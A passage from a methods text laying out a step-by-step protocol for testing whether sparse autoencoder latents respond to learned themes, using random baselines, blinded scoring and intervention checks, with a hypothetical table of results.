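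### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and wants to claim that many of them respond to themes the network learned. The team could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim, the threshold for a pass and the baselines before looking at any latents. For *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, the researchers stored a timestamped record of their analysis code before training the networks for the final tests.
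2. Draw 200 latents at random, excluding only those that are almost never active.
3. Draw 200 units for each baseline: covariance-matched random directions, k-means clusters, and latents from an autoencoder trained on a randomised network. Give random directions thresholds so that they are active as often as the latents.
4. Choose each unit's examples from the same number of active texts. Use separate documents to write and test the descriptions, and hide the type of unit from the judge.
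5. Test each description on texts from the whole activation range, along with inactive texts that resemble the active ones. Use a score that passes both label tests, and rescore with swapped descriptions to find the judge's chance level.
6. Repeat the training and the scoring with different random starts. Chanin found that rescoring the same 1,000 latents, instead of drawing new ones, halved the standard deviation between runs from 0.004 to 0.002, so the choice of latents is a large part of the noise.
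7. Change some of the latents that passed, and compare the effects with those of random pushes of the same length.

The results might look like this:

| Units (200 of each) | Share that pass | Minimum share of latents that exceed this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 60% | |
| Random directions | 10% | 56% |
| K-means clusters | 35% | 38% |
| Latents from a randomised network | 45% | 27% |

The last column uses the formula $(r-b)/(1-b)$. The last row matters most because the claim is about learning. With 200 units of each kind, the gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the minimum share could be as low as 10%. Halving that margin would take about 800 units of each kind.

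Suppose the team then changes 30 randomly chosen latents that passed, and 12 have a larger effect than 95% of random pushes. We would expect one or two to do so by chance. The team could report that at least a quarter of the latents appear to respond to learned themes, give the margin of error, and add that about 40% of the tested latents that passed have an unusually large effect on the output. If the team also showcases five latents in the paper, it should state how many it looked through to find them and give those latents' scores on new texts.
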